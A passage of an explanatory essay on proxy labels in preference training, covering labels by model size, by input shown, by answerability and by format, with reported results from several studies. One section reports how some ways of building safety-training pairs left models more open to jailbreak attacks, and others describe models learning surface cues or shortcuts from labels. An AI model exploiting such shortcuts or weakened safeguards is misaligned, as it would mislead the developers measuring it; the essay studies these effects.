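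*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the OLMo 3 models, describes an attempt to improve an older pipeline in which a judge ranked responses from several models. Using stronger models to write the responses brought no gain, probably because the chosen and rejected responses had become too similar. The developers got their best results by combining pairs labelled by model size with pairs judged by a GPT model, since the two kinds improved different benchmarks.

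### Why two weak teachers can improve a stronger student

Geng and colleagues proved a version of their hypothesis for linear classifiers. An input $x$ consists of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers, and its true label is 1 if $\langle\theta^*,x\rangle\ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. A classifier with weights $\theta$ has accuracy $1-\arccos(\alpha)/\pi$, where $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$. A student with cosine $\alpha_0$ learns from a stronger teacher with cosine $\alpha_c$ and a weaker teacher with cosine $\alpha_r<\alpha_c$. For every input, training raises the probability of the stronger teacher's answer and lowers that of the weaker teacher's answer, even when the weaker teacher is right.

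When the teachers agree, the two effects cancel. On average, training moves the student in the direction

$$v=\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|}-\frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

Mistakes that the teachers share drop out of this difference. The part of $v$ that points along $\theta^*$ has length $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$, so it always helps. The rest of $v$ is perpendicular to $\theta^*$ and reflects mistakes that the teachers do not share. With a suitable learning rate, batch size and stopping time, and enough dimensions, the theorem guarantees with high probability that the student improves if

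$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;-\;\alpha_0\,\langle u_0,u_v\rangle\;>\;0$$

Here $u_0$ is the part of the student's weights, scaled to length one, that is perpendicular to $\theta^*$, and $u_v$ is the part of $v$ perpendicular to $\theta^*$. The first term is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student approaches perfect accuracy. The second term is spurious and does harm when the difference between the teachers points towards mistakes the student already makes.

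If the teachers' mistakes are random, the spurious part is usually small, because two random directions in a space of many dimensions are almost perpendicular. In an example from the paper, the student is 80 per cent accurate and the two teachers are 70 and 60 per cent accurate. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90 per cent of randomly drawn teacher pairs improve the student.

The margin is narrower when mistakes are related. In the same example, the cosines are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, and the useful signal is 0.096. If the weaker teacher's mistakes are unrelated to the student's, but the stronger teacher's mistakes have a cosine above 0.25 with the student's, the spurious part exceeds the useful signal and training makes the student worse from the start. Language models trained on much the same web text could plausibly make mistakes that similar.

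The gain also depends on when training stops. If the three models' mistakes are unrelated, stopping at the best moment raises the student's accuracy from 80.0 to only about 80.2 per cent. If training never stops, the student ends up pointing along $v$, having learned only what distinguishes one teacher from the other, and is about 57 per cent accurate, worse than either teacher. The theorem explains why labels based on authorship can help, but gives no reason to expect a large gain or to train for long.

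### Better by which criterion?

The informal argument for these labels is that the stronger model writes better responses on average, so the labels are good enough. This assumes, among other things, that the stronger model is better on the intended criterion.

The size label can favour the worse model when the criterion is safety. Geng and colleagues measured resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving unsafe answers. Qwen 2.5 3B averaged 57.6 on three jailbreak benchmarks, while the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B averaged 71.1. Training on the pair lowered the student's resistance from 90.1 to 74.7, and they suspect that the reversed gap caused the drop.

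This can't be the whole explanation, because training on the pair of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.2 1B also lowered the student's score, to 82.0, even though the 3B model resists jailbreaks better. The original Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1. Geng and colleagues suggest that the prompts, which were the same in all these datasets, did little to bring out differences in safety.

Larger models can also do worse than smaller ones on ordinary skills. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, Qwen 2.5 1.5B scores 14.1 and Qwen 2.5 0.5B scores 25.3. A student trained to prefer the 1.5B model's responses still went from 61.2 to 61.8. When the larger model scores lower on a benchmark, that is a reason to check the student, but it doesn't reliably predict that the student will get worse.

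### How often the larger model is right

A larger model that is better on average may not give the better response in a given pair. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, checked size labels against known answers. They built seven datasets, each from two models in the same family. Three used school maths problems, and four used questions that require several web-style searches. They counted the pairs in which exactly one response gave the correct final answer.

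Such pairs made up only 17.6 to 23.6 per cent of each dataset. Among them, the larger model was right in 84.5 to 89.1 per cent of the search pairs, but in only about 66 per cent of the maths pairs. Their figures imply the following breakdown for three of the datasets:

| Models and task | Only the larger is right | Only the smaller is right | Both right or both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B and 1.7B, search | 17.1% | 2.1% | 80.8% |
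| Qwen3 4B and 1.7B, maths | 13.6% | 6.7% | 79.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B and 1.5B, maths | 15.6% | 8.0% | 76.4% |

The same two Qwen3 models give far more reliable labels on search than on maths, so a developer can't check a pair of models on one task and assume the result holds for another. Part of the difference may come from a format filter that Sun and colleagues applied only to the larger model's search responses.

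In about four-fifths of pairs, the label does not indicate which final answer is correct. Sun and colleagues state that both responses are usually wrong in these pairs. That seems unlikely for the maths problems, since Qwen3 4B and 1.7B score 78.5 and 68.4 per cent on the benchmark the problems come from. The responses may still differ in reasoning quality, which a comparison of final answers would not show.

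Suppose the prompt is "How many days is it from 28 February to 1 March 2024?" The larger model sets out its reasoning in numbered steps, fails to account for the leap year, and answers "1". The smaller model writes only "2", which is correct. The size rule marks the larger model's response as chosen, and DPO raises the probability of everything in it, including the numbered steps and the wrong answer.

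A pair in which only the smaller model is right does little damage to accuracy, because pairs in which only the larger model is right are twice as common in the maths datasets and train the model towards correct answers. But hardly any pairs train it against numbering its steps. If the larger model numbers its steps in 90 per cent of responses and the smaller one in 30 per cent, numbered steps appear 60 percentage points more often in chosen responses than in rejected ones. In the DeepSeek-R1 maths pairs, the chosen response is correct only 7.7 percentage points more often. The first DPO update would therefore move the weight on numbering nearly eight times as far as the weight on correctness.

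All seven datasets still improved the student, Qwen3-8B, on average, but the accuracy of the labels did not predict the size of the gain. The three maths datasets had almost identical label accuracy, between 66.3 and 66.8 per cent, but raised the student's average by 0.8, 2.2 and 4.7 points.

Sun and colleagues also found that the method failed for some model families. ZeroSearch models learn to search by querying another language model that imitates a search engine. Preferring the 7B ZeroSearch model's responses to the 3B model's lowered the student's score on MuSiQue, a benchmark of multi-step questions, by 1.3 points. They suggest this happened because the two sizes had trained against different imitation search engines, so they differed in more than ability. The method failed similarly for a second family, SSRL.

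### What else distinguishes the two authors

The argument from averages also assumes that other differences between the models do no harm. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for how well a single stylistic feature reveals the label. Suppose the feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen model's responses and a share $p_r$ of the rejected model's. Someone who sees only this feature, and guesses at random when both responses have it or neither does, can identify the chosen response with accuracy

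$$\frac12+\frac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

In the example with numbered steps, the accuracy is 80 per cent.

An average over the whole dataset can hide the problem. Suppose the larger model uses headings in 60 per cent of its maths answers and 20 per cent of its essays, while the smaller model does the reverse. With equal numbers of maths and essay prompts, both models use headings 40 per cent of the time, so headings appear unrelated to the label. Yet within each type of prompt, headings predict the chosen response 70 per cent of the time, and a language model can easily distinguish maths prompts from essay prompts.

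Curci and colleagues tested the consequences using a dataset of responses from many models, labelled by a language-model judge. They kept the prompts but replaced the responses with new ones from Qwen3-4B, always labelled as chosen, and Qwen3-0.6B, always labelled as rejected. All six student models improved on average when trained on the original data. When trained on the data labelled by model size, three got worse, and the others stayed level or improved much less.

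They also trained OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model the original dataset was made for. Its average score on four benchmarks rose by 4.80 points with the original data. With size-labelled pairs, it fell by 0.14 points on average across several pairs of models. In training, the students ranked the size-labelled pairs correctly more often and by wider margins than the original ones. If the students had learned to recognize which model wrote each response, they would be expected to show high training accuracy but little improvement on benchmarks.

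These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who matched the original OLMo 2 preference data using only Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B. The two studies used students of different sizes and different pairs of models. Geng and colleagues paired neighbouring sizes in their main experiments, whereas Qwen3-4B has almost seven times as many parameters as Qwen3-0.6B. Models further apart in size may also differ more in style. But Curci and colleagues also saw poor results with closer pairs, such as Gemma 2 27B over 9B, so the size gap can't fully explain why the two studies' results differ.

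Curci and colleagues' main comparison changes both the variety of models writing the responses and the source of the labels. To separate the two, they added more models but still labelled by model size, without a judge. This recovered part of the lost performance for most students. With three or more sizes, a middle-sized model's responses can be chosen in some pairs and rejected in others, so its habits predict the label less well, but the habits of the largest and smallest models still predict it.

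Adding models may not help if each model's responses are still always chosen or always rejected. This was the case when Sun and colleagues trained a student on all three maths datasets together. The student averaged 74.9, below the 77.2 it reached with the best single dataset and close to the average for the three separately. Training on each dataset separately and then merging the weight changes raised the score to 79.3.

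Sun and colleagues also observed students picking up the habits of particular models. Before training, Qwen3-8B verified information in 57 per cent of a sample of search tasks and adapted its search strategy in 24 per cent. After it learned to prefer the larger Search-R1 model, it verified information in 5 per cent and adapted its strategy in 89 per cent. Training on the Qwen3 pair instead raised verification to 76 per cent and reduced adaptation to 15 per cent. Both students improved on the search benchmarks, but the Search-R1 student would have been much worse for someone who relied on it to check its facts.

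### Pairs from different models in safety training

Wang and colleagues tested labels based on authorship in safety training, using six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They built preference data from the same 10,000 safety-related prompts in several ways and trained each model with DPO. They then tried to jailbreak the models with 100 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4o gave the response the worst of five harmfulness ratings. Averaging their results over the six models gives:

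| How the pairs were built | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Human-preferred response from an existing dataset over the model's own | 57% |
| Larger model's response over the model's own | 55% |
| GPT-4o's response over the model's own | 54% |
| Best and worst of responses from six similar models, picked by a reward model | 28% |
| Original dataset with human labels | 26% |
| Best and worst of responses from 11 models, including GPT-4o, picked by a reward model | 22% |
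| Best and worst of the model's own responses, picked by a reward model | 14% |

The first three rows, where the source of a response decides its label, have by far the most successful attacks. Text from stronger models is not harmful in itself, since the pool of 11 models contained plenty of it and led to less than half as many successful attacks. But the comparison changes more than the source of the responses, because a reward model had checked the pairs in that pool, while nothing had checked whether GPT-4o's response to a given request was safer than the student's.

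Wang and colleagues conclude that pairs whose responses came from different sources taught the students surface cues. When GPT-4o's response was always the chosen one, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier could tell chosen from rejected responses almost perfectly. When the student wrote both responses, they were harder to tell apart, and the loss fell slowly.

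Easy separation does not by itself show that the cue was superficial. If GPT-4o refused the harmful requests and the students complied, a classifier could separate the responses by the property that the labels were meant to record. The high rate of successful attacks makes this explanation less likely, because students that had learned to refuse should have resisted better.

Wang and colleagues could not find the cue. They took the pairs with human-preferred responses, on which 51 per cent of attacks succeeded against one of the models, and removed suspected cues one at a time. The success rate was 49 per cent after matching the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses, 60 per cent after removing formatting artefacts, and 53 per cent after keeping only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt. The students may have used a subtler cue or a combination of cues. They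 may also have learned poorly from text unlike their own, which would be a different problem from learning a proxy.

Across the six models and seven ways of building the pairs, attacks succeeded least often when the classifier could separate the responses moderately well. Responses that are harder to separate may differ too little in safety for a model to learn from.

The damage was specific to safety. When Wang and colleagues built preference pairs in the same ways from general prompts, the trained models scored almost the same on five common benchmarks. A developer who tested the method only on general tasks would have had no reason to expect it to harm safety.

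### Reward scores and the style of particular models

If authors leave recognizable traces, a reward model may come to favour some authors' styles. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for this in five public reward models. They measured how typical a response $y$ is of a language model $m$ by the log-probability that $m$ assigns to it, divided by its length in bytes:

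$$s_m(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{\text{bytes}(y)}\sum_t \log P_m(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Plain, predictable text scores high with every model. To isolate what is typical of one model, Fein and colleagues took the score that model gave a response and subtracted the median score from the other models in a group of ten. They then computed the rank correlation between this difference and the reward, using 4,800 responses from 24 models to real user prompts.

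For each reward model, the average absolute correlation was between 0.08 and 0.12. That is weak, but every reward model had absolute correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with some language models, positive for some and negative for others. Squaring these larger figures suggests that a single model's style can account for 4 to 16 per cent of the variation in how responses rank. The older reward model in the study was no more affected than the newer ones.

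Such a correlation doesn't prove that the reward depends on style, because responses typical of a capable model may be better and the study did not hold quality fixed. Rewriting the same answer in the styles of several models and comparing the scores would be a cleaner test. The correlations did persist when Fein and colleagues changed the set of language models and how they measured length.

The study also doesn't trace the effect to labels based on authorship. Fein and colleagues point out that Llama, Qwen and Gemma models wrote much of the text in widely used preference datasets, which could teach a reward model to favour or penalize their styles regardless of how the labels were assigned. The effect could also come from the reward model's base model, since earlier work found that reward models rank responses from their own lineage slightly higher. If a developer builds the policy and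 the reward model from the same base model, part of the reward could therefore be for familiar phrasing.

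## Labels assigned by what the model was shown

When different models write the two responses in a pair, differences in style can reveal which one is labelled chosen. A developer can avoid this by having one model write both responses and changing only the input. The two inputs may be an excerpt and a whole document, a question with and without search results, or two opposite instructions. The labelling rule then marks the response to the better input as chosen. A better input makes a better response more likely but doesn't guarantee one, so the input is still a proxy.

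### LongPO step by step

LongPO, the method behind the document example, teaches a model that reads short texts well to read much longer ones. Chen and colleagues first applied it to Mistral-7B, using books, scientific papers and computer code of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. The procedure has four steps:

1. Cut a document into chunks of up to 32,000 tokens and pick up to four of them at random.
2. Show the model one chunk, ask it for four questions, and keep one question at random.
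3. Have the model answer the question twice, once from the chunk and once from the whole document. Mark the first answer as chosen and the second as rejected.
4. Train the model on this pair with the whole document as the prompt.

The model thus learns to give the same answer when it reads everything as it gave when it read only one part. Chen and colleagues removed censored and repetitive responses but did not check whether the chosen answer was better. The filtering left about 45,000 training examples, each of which can cover several chunks of one document.

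The label is valid if the chunk contains everything in the document that is relevant to the question and the model answers better from the chunk than from the full text. Chen and colleagues meet the first condition by writing the question from the chunk, instead of starting with a question and searching for text that answers it.

LongPO also changes the DPO loss. In ordinary DPO, the reference model reads the same prompt as the policy. LongPO gives it only the chunk, because it reads long documents badly. For a single question, the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$ with

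$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x_L)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x_S)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x_L)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x_S)}\right]$$

where $x_L$ is the question with the whole document and $x_S$ is the question with the chunk. The full loss multiplies this term by 0.01 and adds ordinary next-token training on the document, the questions and the chosen answers.

Chen and colleagues compared LongPO with two simpler ways of using the same data. InfiniteBench tests summarization and question answering on texts of more than 100,000 tokens, RULER uses synthetic retrieval and reasoning tasks, and LongBench-Chat uses GPT-4 to grade answers about long documents.

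| Training of Mistral-7B | InfiniteBench | RULER | LongBench-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.82 | 66.4 | 4.10 |
| Imitating the chosen answers | 30.03 | 73.15 | 4.25 |
| Ordinary DPO | 25.56 | 65.62 | 4.08 |
| LongPO | 39.27 | 86.06 | 5.42 |

LongPO kept the model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with short prompts, at about 59, while the two simpler methods lowered short-context scores. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, rose from 27.12 to 40.48 on InfiniteBench but did not improve on LongBench-Chat.

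The last two rows of the table use the same pairs and labels, yet ordinary DPO did worse on all three benchmarks than imitating only the chosen answers. Most of LongPO's advantage over DPO therefore comes from the input given to the reference model. The experiment shows that pairs labelled this way can be useful, but it gives little evidence of how many labels are right, because it has no run with corrected labels.

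### A question that needs a later chapter

The model is told to write questions that connect themes "across the entire document", although it sees only a chunk. Some questions may therefore go beyond that chunk.

Suppose one document in the running example is an accident report. The chunk is chapter 3, in which investigators suspect a faulty valve, and the question is "What caused the accident?" The model answers that the valve failed when it sees only the chunk, but that an operator made a mistake when it sees the whole report, because chapter 9 rules out the valve. The excerpt rule marks the valve answer as chosen. Training then makes the model more likely to blame the valve when the prompt includes chapter 9.

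LongPO's loss gives this pair extra weight. Suppose that, when reading only chapter 3, the model finds the valve answer 10,000 times as likely as the operator answer, and when reading the whole report it finds the operator answer 100 times as likely. With $\beta=0.1$, Chen and colleagues' value, the margin at the start of training is

$$m=0.1\,\big(\ln\tfrac{1}{100}-\ln 10{,}000\big)\approx-1.38$$

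The size of an update is proportional to $1-\sigma(m)$, which is 0.80 here. Ordinary DPO starts every pair at $m=0$, where this factor is 0.5. The loss puts more weight on any pair where shortening the input changed the model's answer a lot, whether shortening it removed a distraction or the evidence.

The damage could spread beyond the single wrong answer. An answer written from chapter 3 never cites chapter 9, but an answer written from the whole report sometimes does. If 40 per cent of the rejected answers cite material outside the chunk and none of the chosen ones do, a policy can lower its loss by citing less of the document, even though it is being trained to read long documents.

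The design gives reason to expect this failure, but the published results neither confirm it nor rule it out. LongPO raised Mistral-7B's score on questions about whole books from 4.93 to 23.51, so any such errors did not outweigh the benefits on that test. A more direct check would use only questions whose evidence lies in two chapters far apart and count how often training turns a right answer into a wrong one.

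### Two answers of equal merit

Suppose a user asks when a customer must pay, and the contract gives 45 days in clause 7 and repeats this in Schedule 2, near the end. The model writes "45 days, under clause 7" when shown the excerpt and "45 days, under clause 7 and Schedule 2" when shown the whole contract. Both answers are correct and supported. If the user only wants the number of days, neither is better, but the excerpt rule still marks the answer written from the excerpt as chosen.

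One such label does little harm, but many of them add up because they all favor the same kind of answer. The document example had no pairs of equal merit. Suppose instead that 500 of its 1,000 pairs are equally good, the excerpt answer is better in 400, and the other answer is better in 100. The better-supported answer is then chosen 400 times and rejected 100 times, for a mean difference of 0.3. The excerpt answer is chosen every time, for a mean difference of 1. The first update therefore moves the proxy's weight more than three times as far as the criterion's, compared with about 1.7 times as far in the original example, where the mean differences were 1 and 0.6.

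Dropping the 500 equal pairs brings the ratio back to 1 to 0.6. Labelling them by coin flip has the same effect on average, because the labels for and against the excerpt cancel out. Neither step corrects the 100 wrong labels. To correct those, someone has to compare the answers with the criterion.

### Checking answers instead of inputs

*SoLoPO* (Sun, Liao and colleagues, 2025) learns from short texts, as LongPO does, but labels the pairs differently. It uses questions from MuSiQue, which come with known answers and supporting documents. The short input contains the relevant documents and averages 1,100 tokens. The long input adds unrelated documents and averages 7,500. The model writes 32 answers from the short input, and a program picks a chosen and a rejected answer by checking them against the known one. Both answers come from the same input, so their labels can't be predicted from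 the input they came from.

Training has two parts. The first is ordinary preference optimization on the short input. The second adds a penalty proportional to

$$\big|\,r(x_S,y_w)-r(x_L,y_w)\,\big|$$

where $r$ is the reward implied by the policy. This pushes the policy to value the chosen answer equally whether or not unrelated documents surround the evidence. The penalty leaves out the rejected answer, partly because that answer may be a bare "No answer", which is a poor thing to carry over to the longer text.

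The paper also tests the public LongPO model that Chen and colleagues released and a new model trained with LongPO's loss on the answer-checked pairs. All models in this table started from Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | LongBench v1 questions | RULER questions | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 44.0 | 29.3 |
| LongPO, public model | 32.9 | 45.9 | 33.3 |
| LongPO's loss on checked pairs | 43.7 | 52.2 | 29.6 |
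| SoLoPO with DPO | 47.8 | 62.8 | 35.2 |

Sun and colleagues suggest that SoLoPO may beat the public LongPO model because LongPO never ensures that the chosen answer is better. The table partly supports this. Training on checked pairs gave much better results than training on LongPO's pairs on the two sets of question-answering tasks, which resemble the MuSiQue training questions. On LongBench v2, which has longer and more varied tasks, it gave worse results than LongPO's pairs and hardly better results than no training. The two datasets also differ in subject, size and document length, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of wrong labels. A cleaner test would keep LongPO's documents and questions and correct only the labels.

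SoLoPO needs questions with known answers and known evidence, which most long documents lack. It also gains nothing from short inputs when a task needs the whole text. In translation, for example, the short and long inputs are identical, so the method reduces to ordinary preference optimization. For the accident report, a valid short input would have to include both chapter 3 and chapter 9.

### Pairs in which either input can win

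A developer can also generate answers from two different inputs and choose between them by accuracy. *RPO* (retrieval preference optimization; Yan, Liu and Ling, 2025) does this for models that answer with the help of search results. The model answers each question once with retrieved text and once from memory. A pair enters the training data only if exactly one of the two answers is correct, and that answer becomes the chosen one.

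Some pairs therefore favour the answer based on retrieved text, and others favour the one from memory. For the first kind, Yan and colleagues also require the retrieved text to contain the right answer, so that a lucky guess doesn't count as good use of a source. For the second kind, the model must have answered correctly from memory and then incorrectly after reading the retrieved text. The rule drops pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong, so it never ranks two equally accurate answers.

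The source of an answer can still predict the label if one kind of pair is more common. But because every label is correct, a learner will rely on the source only to the extent that it can't judge accuracy.

RPO adds a term to the DPO loss that concerns the retrieved text itself:

$$\pm\frac{\beta}{|D|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(D\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(D\mid x)}$$

Here $D$ is the retrieved text, $|D|$ is its length, and $x$ is the question. The sign is positive when the answer based on the text wins and negative when it loses. The term is meant to make the model judge the text's relevance while it answers.

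With LLaMA2-7B, RPO raised accuracy from 48.8 to 55.8 per cent on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and from 22.0 to 45.3 per cent on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. DPO on pairs filtered the same way reached 53.6 and 43.5 per cent, so most of the gain did not depend on RPO's new term.

A harder test used PopQA questions for which all the retrieved text was wrong. The untrained model answered 18.6 per cent correctly, the DPO model 19.3 per cent and the RPO model 23.5 per cent. Training on pairs in both directions was therefore not enough to make the DPO model resist bad sources. The test doesn't show how much better a model could have done, because a model of this size may have been unable to answer many of the questions even without the wrong text.

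### When the label depends on whether the context can answer

In the methods so far, every chosen response answers the question, but a model that works from retrieved text should sometimes decline to answer. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) built preference pairs for this purpose from 100 questions on criminal law in Victoria, Australia.

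Each question had six sets of passages. Three sets contained nine distractors and the passage with the answer. The other three contained ten distractors and left out that passage and everything else on the same topic. Four language models answered from each set, which gave 2,400 responses. Another model classified each response as an answer or an abstention and graded the answers.

The labelling rule compares two responses to the same question and passages. If the passages include the one needed to answer the question, an answer beats an abstention. The rule ranks two answers by support in the passages, then by correctness, then by completeness. If the needed passage is missing, an abstention beats any answer. Franzone and colleagues discarded the 2,380 of 3,600 comparisons that had no winner under this rule.

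| What decided the label | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Answer over abstention, passage present | 610 |
| Abstention over answer, passage absent | 347 |
| Better support in the passages | 169 |
| Correctness | 56 |
| Completeness | 38 |
| Total | 1,220 |

Abstention is preferred in 36 per cent of the 957 pairs that compare it with an answer. A reward model that always favours answering, or always favours abstaining, would get many of these pairs wrong. To fit them all, it has to compare the question with the passages, which is what the labels are meant to train it to do.

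The rule still contains a proxy, because when the passage is present it ranks any answer, even a wrong or unsupported one, above an honest abstention such as "I can't tell from these passages". In the sets with randomly chosen distractors, 78.5 per cent of responses were answers, but only 64.0 per cent of all responses were correct, complete and fully supported answers. Nearly one answer in five therefore had some fault.

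Length is another easy clue. Abstentions averaged about 11 tokens, while the answers they competed with averaged about 100. Franzone and colleagues therefore used a model to rewrite many of the pairs. It replaced short abstentions that had won with longer ones, and short abstentions that had lost with confident answers made up without using the passages.

Training on the rewritten pairs looked much more successful. On legal test pairs, Ministral-8B scored 59.3 per cent before training and 61.9 per cent after training on the original legal pairs. It scored 81.8 per cent after training on the rewritten pairs, and 84.9 per cent when training also included 1,600 pairs from ContextualJudgeBench, a general benchmark for answers based on a given context.

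However, the rewriting replaces the losing abstentions with made-up answers, so abstentions now almost never lose. A reward model could be right on nearly every pair that contains an abstention by favouring anything that reads like one, without checking whether the passages answer the question. Franzone and colleagues rewrote the test pairs in the same way, so the high scores don't rule out this shortcut.

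Results on the general benchmark are evidence against a blanket tendency to abstain in the model trained on both datasets. Its accuracy rose from 74.4 to 93.0 per cent when the context contained the answer, and from 30.0 to 78.0 per cent when it did not. Blanket abstention would have lowered the first figure. But the general training pairs included both situations and may have prevented the model from learning this shortcut. Training on the rewritten legal pairs alone and then comparing sound answers with needless abstentions would be decisive.

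The opposite bias, towards answering even when the context lacks the answer, is already well documented. Skywork-Reward-8B, a public reward model, got only 2 per cent of the general benchmark's pairs right when the context lacked the answer, against 70 per cent when it contained the answer, as one would expect if the model favoured answering in both situations. Labels based on answerability can correct this, provided that they also rank abstention below answering when the context contains the answer.

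A benchmark can miss the shortcut for the same reason that a training set can. *RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested 45 reward models on answers based on retrieved text. Its abstention test uses only questions that cannot be answered from that text, so a reward model that always favoured abstention would score 100 per cent. The best reward models in the 2024 results scored 84.8 per cent. A high score shows that a reward model accepts abstention, but not that it can tell when abstention is needed.

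### Contrasting instructions

An instruction to the model can also decide the label. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) had the same model respond to a conversation twice, once with a short note asking for a harmless response and once with a note asking for a harmful one. It labeled the response to the "harmless" note as the preferred one, with no further check. It used the same method for helpfulness and for story outlines.

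Yang and colleagues recognized that the notes could introduce other differences, so they recommend wording the two notes as similarly as possible to make the responses differ mainly in the intended quality. This removes some accidental differences, but not those that come with the quality. For example, a model asked to be unhelpful may write less, and the labels would then also favour longer responses.

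To test whether the labels were useful, Yang and colleagues kept the same responses and relabeled them by having the model that wrote them choose the better one in each pair. They then trained a policy on each set of labels and used GPT-4 to compare the results.

| Task | Instruction labels preferred, 7B model | Instruction labels preferred, 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 86.0% | 54.6% |
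| Helpfulness on the same prompts | 75.8% | 53.2% |
| Helpfulness on general prompts | 86.3% | 47.3% |
| Story outlines | 88.8% | 36.4% |

The small model was better at following the notes than at judging the results, so input-based labels were the better guide. The larger model was a better judge, and for outlines its own labels were clearly preferable. So whether input-based labels are good enough depends on what other labeller is available.

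The trained reward models agreed only modestly with people. On 2,000 pairs with human labels, the reward model built from the 30B model's responses matched the labels on 66.7 per cent of the helpfulness pairs and 55.9 per cent of the harmlessness pairs, where guessing would give 50. One likely reason is that each human-labelled pair contains two ordinary responses, which differ less than a response written to be harmless and one written to be harmful. A reward model that is unreliable on close cases can still improve a policy in roughly the intended way. Human raters gave the final policy's responses 5.59 for harmlessness on a scale from 1 to 8, compared with 3.41 for the untrained model's.

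### Answers that must follow an altered passage

Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, wanted models to follow a supplied passage even when it contradicts what they learned in training. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and changed some of them in the passage. In one passage, the English footballer Bobby Moore is a US citizen and Željko Komšić is the US head of state. For the question of who is head of state in Moore's country of citizenship, the chosen answer is Komšić and the rejected answer is Charles III.

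The labels are meant to track agreement with the passage, and every label is correct by that standard. But the chosen answer is also always false in the real world and the rejected one always true, so a model that knows the facts could identify the chosen answer in every pair without reading the passage. No pair has an accurate passage and a false rejected answer, so the data can't distinguish a model that follows the passage from one that favours falsehoods.

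Training did change how models used the passage. On single-fact questions, Qwen2-7B gave the passage's answer 24.0 per cent of the time before training and 74.3 per cent afterwards. Training it only to imitate the chosen answers raised the figure to just 24.8 per cent. A general tendency to give false answers can't fully explain the rise to 74.3 per cent, because a model that merely avoided the true answer would have no way to arrive at the particular false one in the passage.

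These test passages were also altered, so the result doesn't show what happens when a passage is accurate. Bi and colleagues report that training did no harm on TruthfulQA, but that benchmark normally gives the model no passage to follow. A more informative test would supply accurate passages and check whether the model still repeats them. Another could supply passages that don't mention the answer, since a model that had learned to distrust its memory might then reject a fact it knows. The design could produce either failure, but these tests haven't demonstrated either one.

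Unlike Context-DPO's pairs, RPO's sometimes favour the model's memory over the retrieved text. The two methods have different aims, so neither set of labels is wrong. A developer who wants a model to summarize a fictional story faithfully needs Context-DPO's criterion, while one who wants true answers from unreliable search results needs RPO's.

### Degraded images

The same design works for models that read images. The model describes a photograph once from a clear copy and once from a blurred one, and the rule marks the description from the clear copy as chosen. Both descriptions then go into training with the clear photograph. The intended criterion is whether the photograph supports the description.

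Blurring an image doesn't always make the description worse. The model may write "a person holding something red" from the blurred copy, which is vague but true, and "a woman holding a red umbrella" from the clear copy when the object is a kite. The rule labels the second description as preferred. If clear images usually produce more detail, the policy can also learn to add detail without relying more on the image.

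Removing the photographs from the training data helps separate these lessons. A developer trains one copy of the model on the complete pairs and another on the same pairs without the photographs, then tests both with photographs present. If both improve equally, the text of the responses is enough to explain the gain, and there is no evidence that training taught the model to use the photographs. This is a special case of removing the prompt, a check that applies to any preference pairs.

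An equal gain doesn't prove that the labels are wrong. Descriptions from blurred images may contain so many implausible objects that a reader could reject them without seeing the picture, and learning to avoid such objects is useful. A stricter test pairs each photograph with two equally detailed and plausible descriptions, only one of which is true. For instance, the same two descriptions could accompany a photograph of a red umbrella and another of a red kite. The correct choice reverses when the photograph changes, so a model that judges only the text can do no better than chance.

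## Labels that follow format and length

A response's format and length are always visible in the text, unlike its source. Some developers label pairs by format or length on purpose. More often, a person or a model judges the responses and tends to favour one format.

### Three bold headings over two

Geng and colleagues, who matched the results of an expensive dataset using labels based on model size, also ran a small experiment on format. They defined quality as the number of bold headings in a response, so every label was correct by definition.

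In one experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct responded to prompts from the Tülu 3 data that had an added request for bold sections. Each response had to have an exact number of headings, which a program checked. The same model was then trained on 16,384 examples and tested by counting the headings it wrote for new prompts.

| Training | Average number of headings |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| DPO, three headings over two | 81.1 |
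| DPO, two headings over three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three headings in both responses | 6.1 |
| Imitating responses with three headings | 4.4 |
| Imitating responses with nine headings | 24.6 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three headings made it write fewer headings than before. Training it to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two made it write 81 headings, with nearly every word becoming a separate heading. Reversing the preference lowered the count, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings barely changed it. The increase therefore came from the difference between the paired responses, not from training on bold text.

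The training pairs contain no response with more than three headings, so they can't establish whether a fourth would make a response better or worse. Suppose the learned reward is $w$ points per heading. The loss on each pair is then $-\log\sigma(w)$, which falls as $w$ grows, and a response with 81 headings scores $78w$ more than the highest-scoring response in the training data. A reward that peaked at three headings would fit the labels just as well.

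The figure of 81 is probably close to a worst case. The training prompts asked for bold sections, and Geng and colleagues tried several training settings and kept the one that did best on validation prompts, presumably the one that produced the most headings. A developer who cared about readable answers would have stopped much earlier.

### Always preferring the shorter solution

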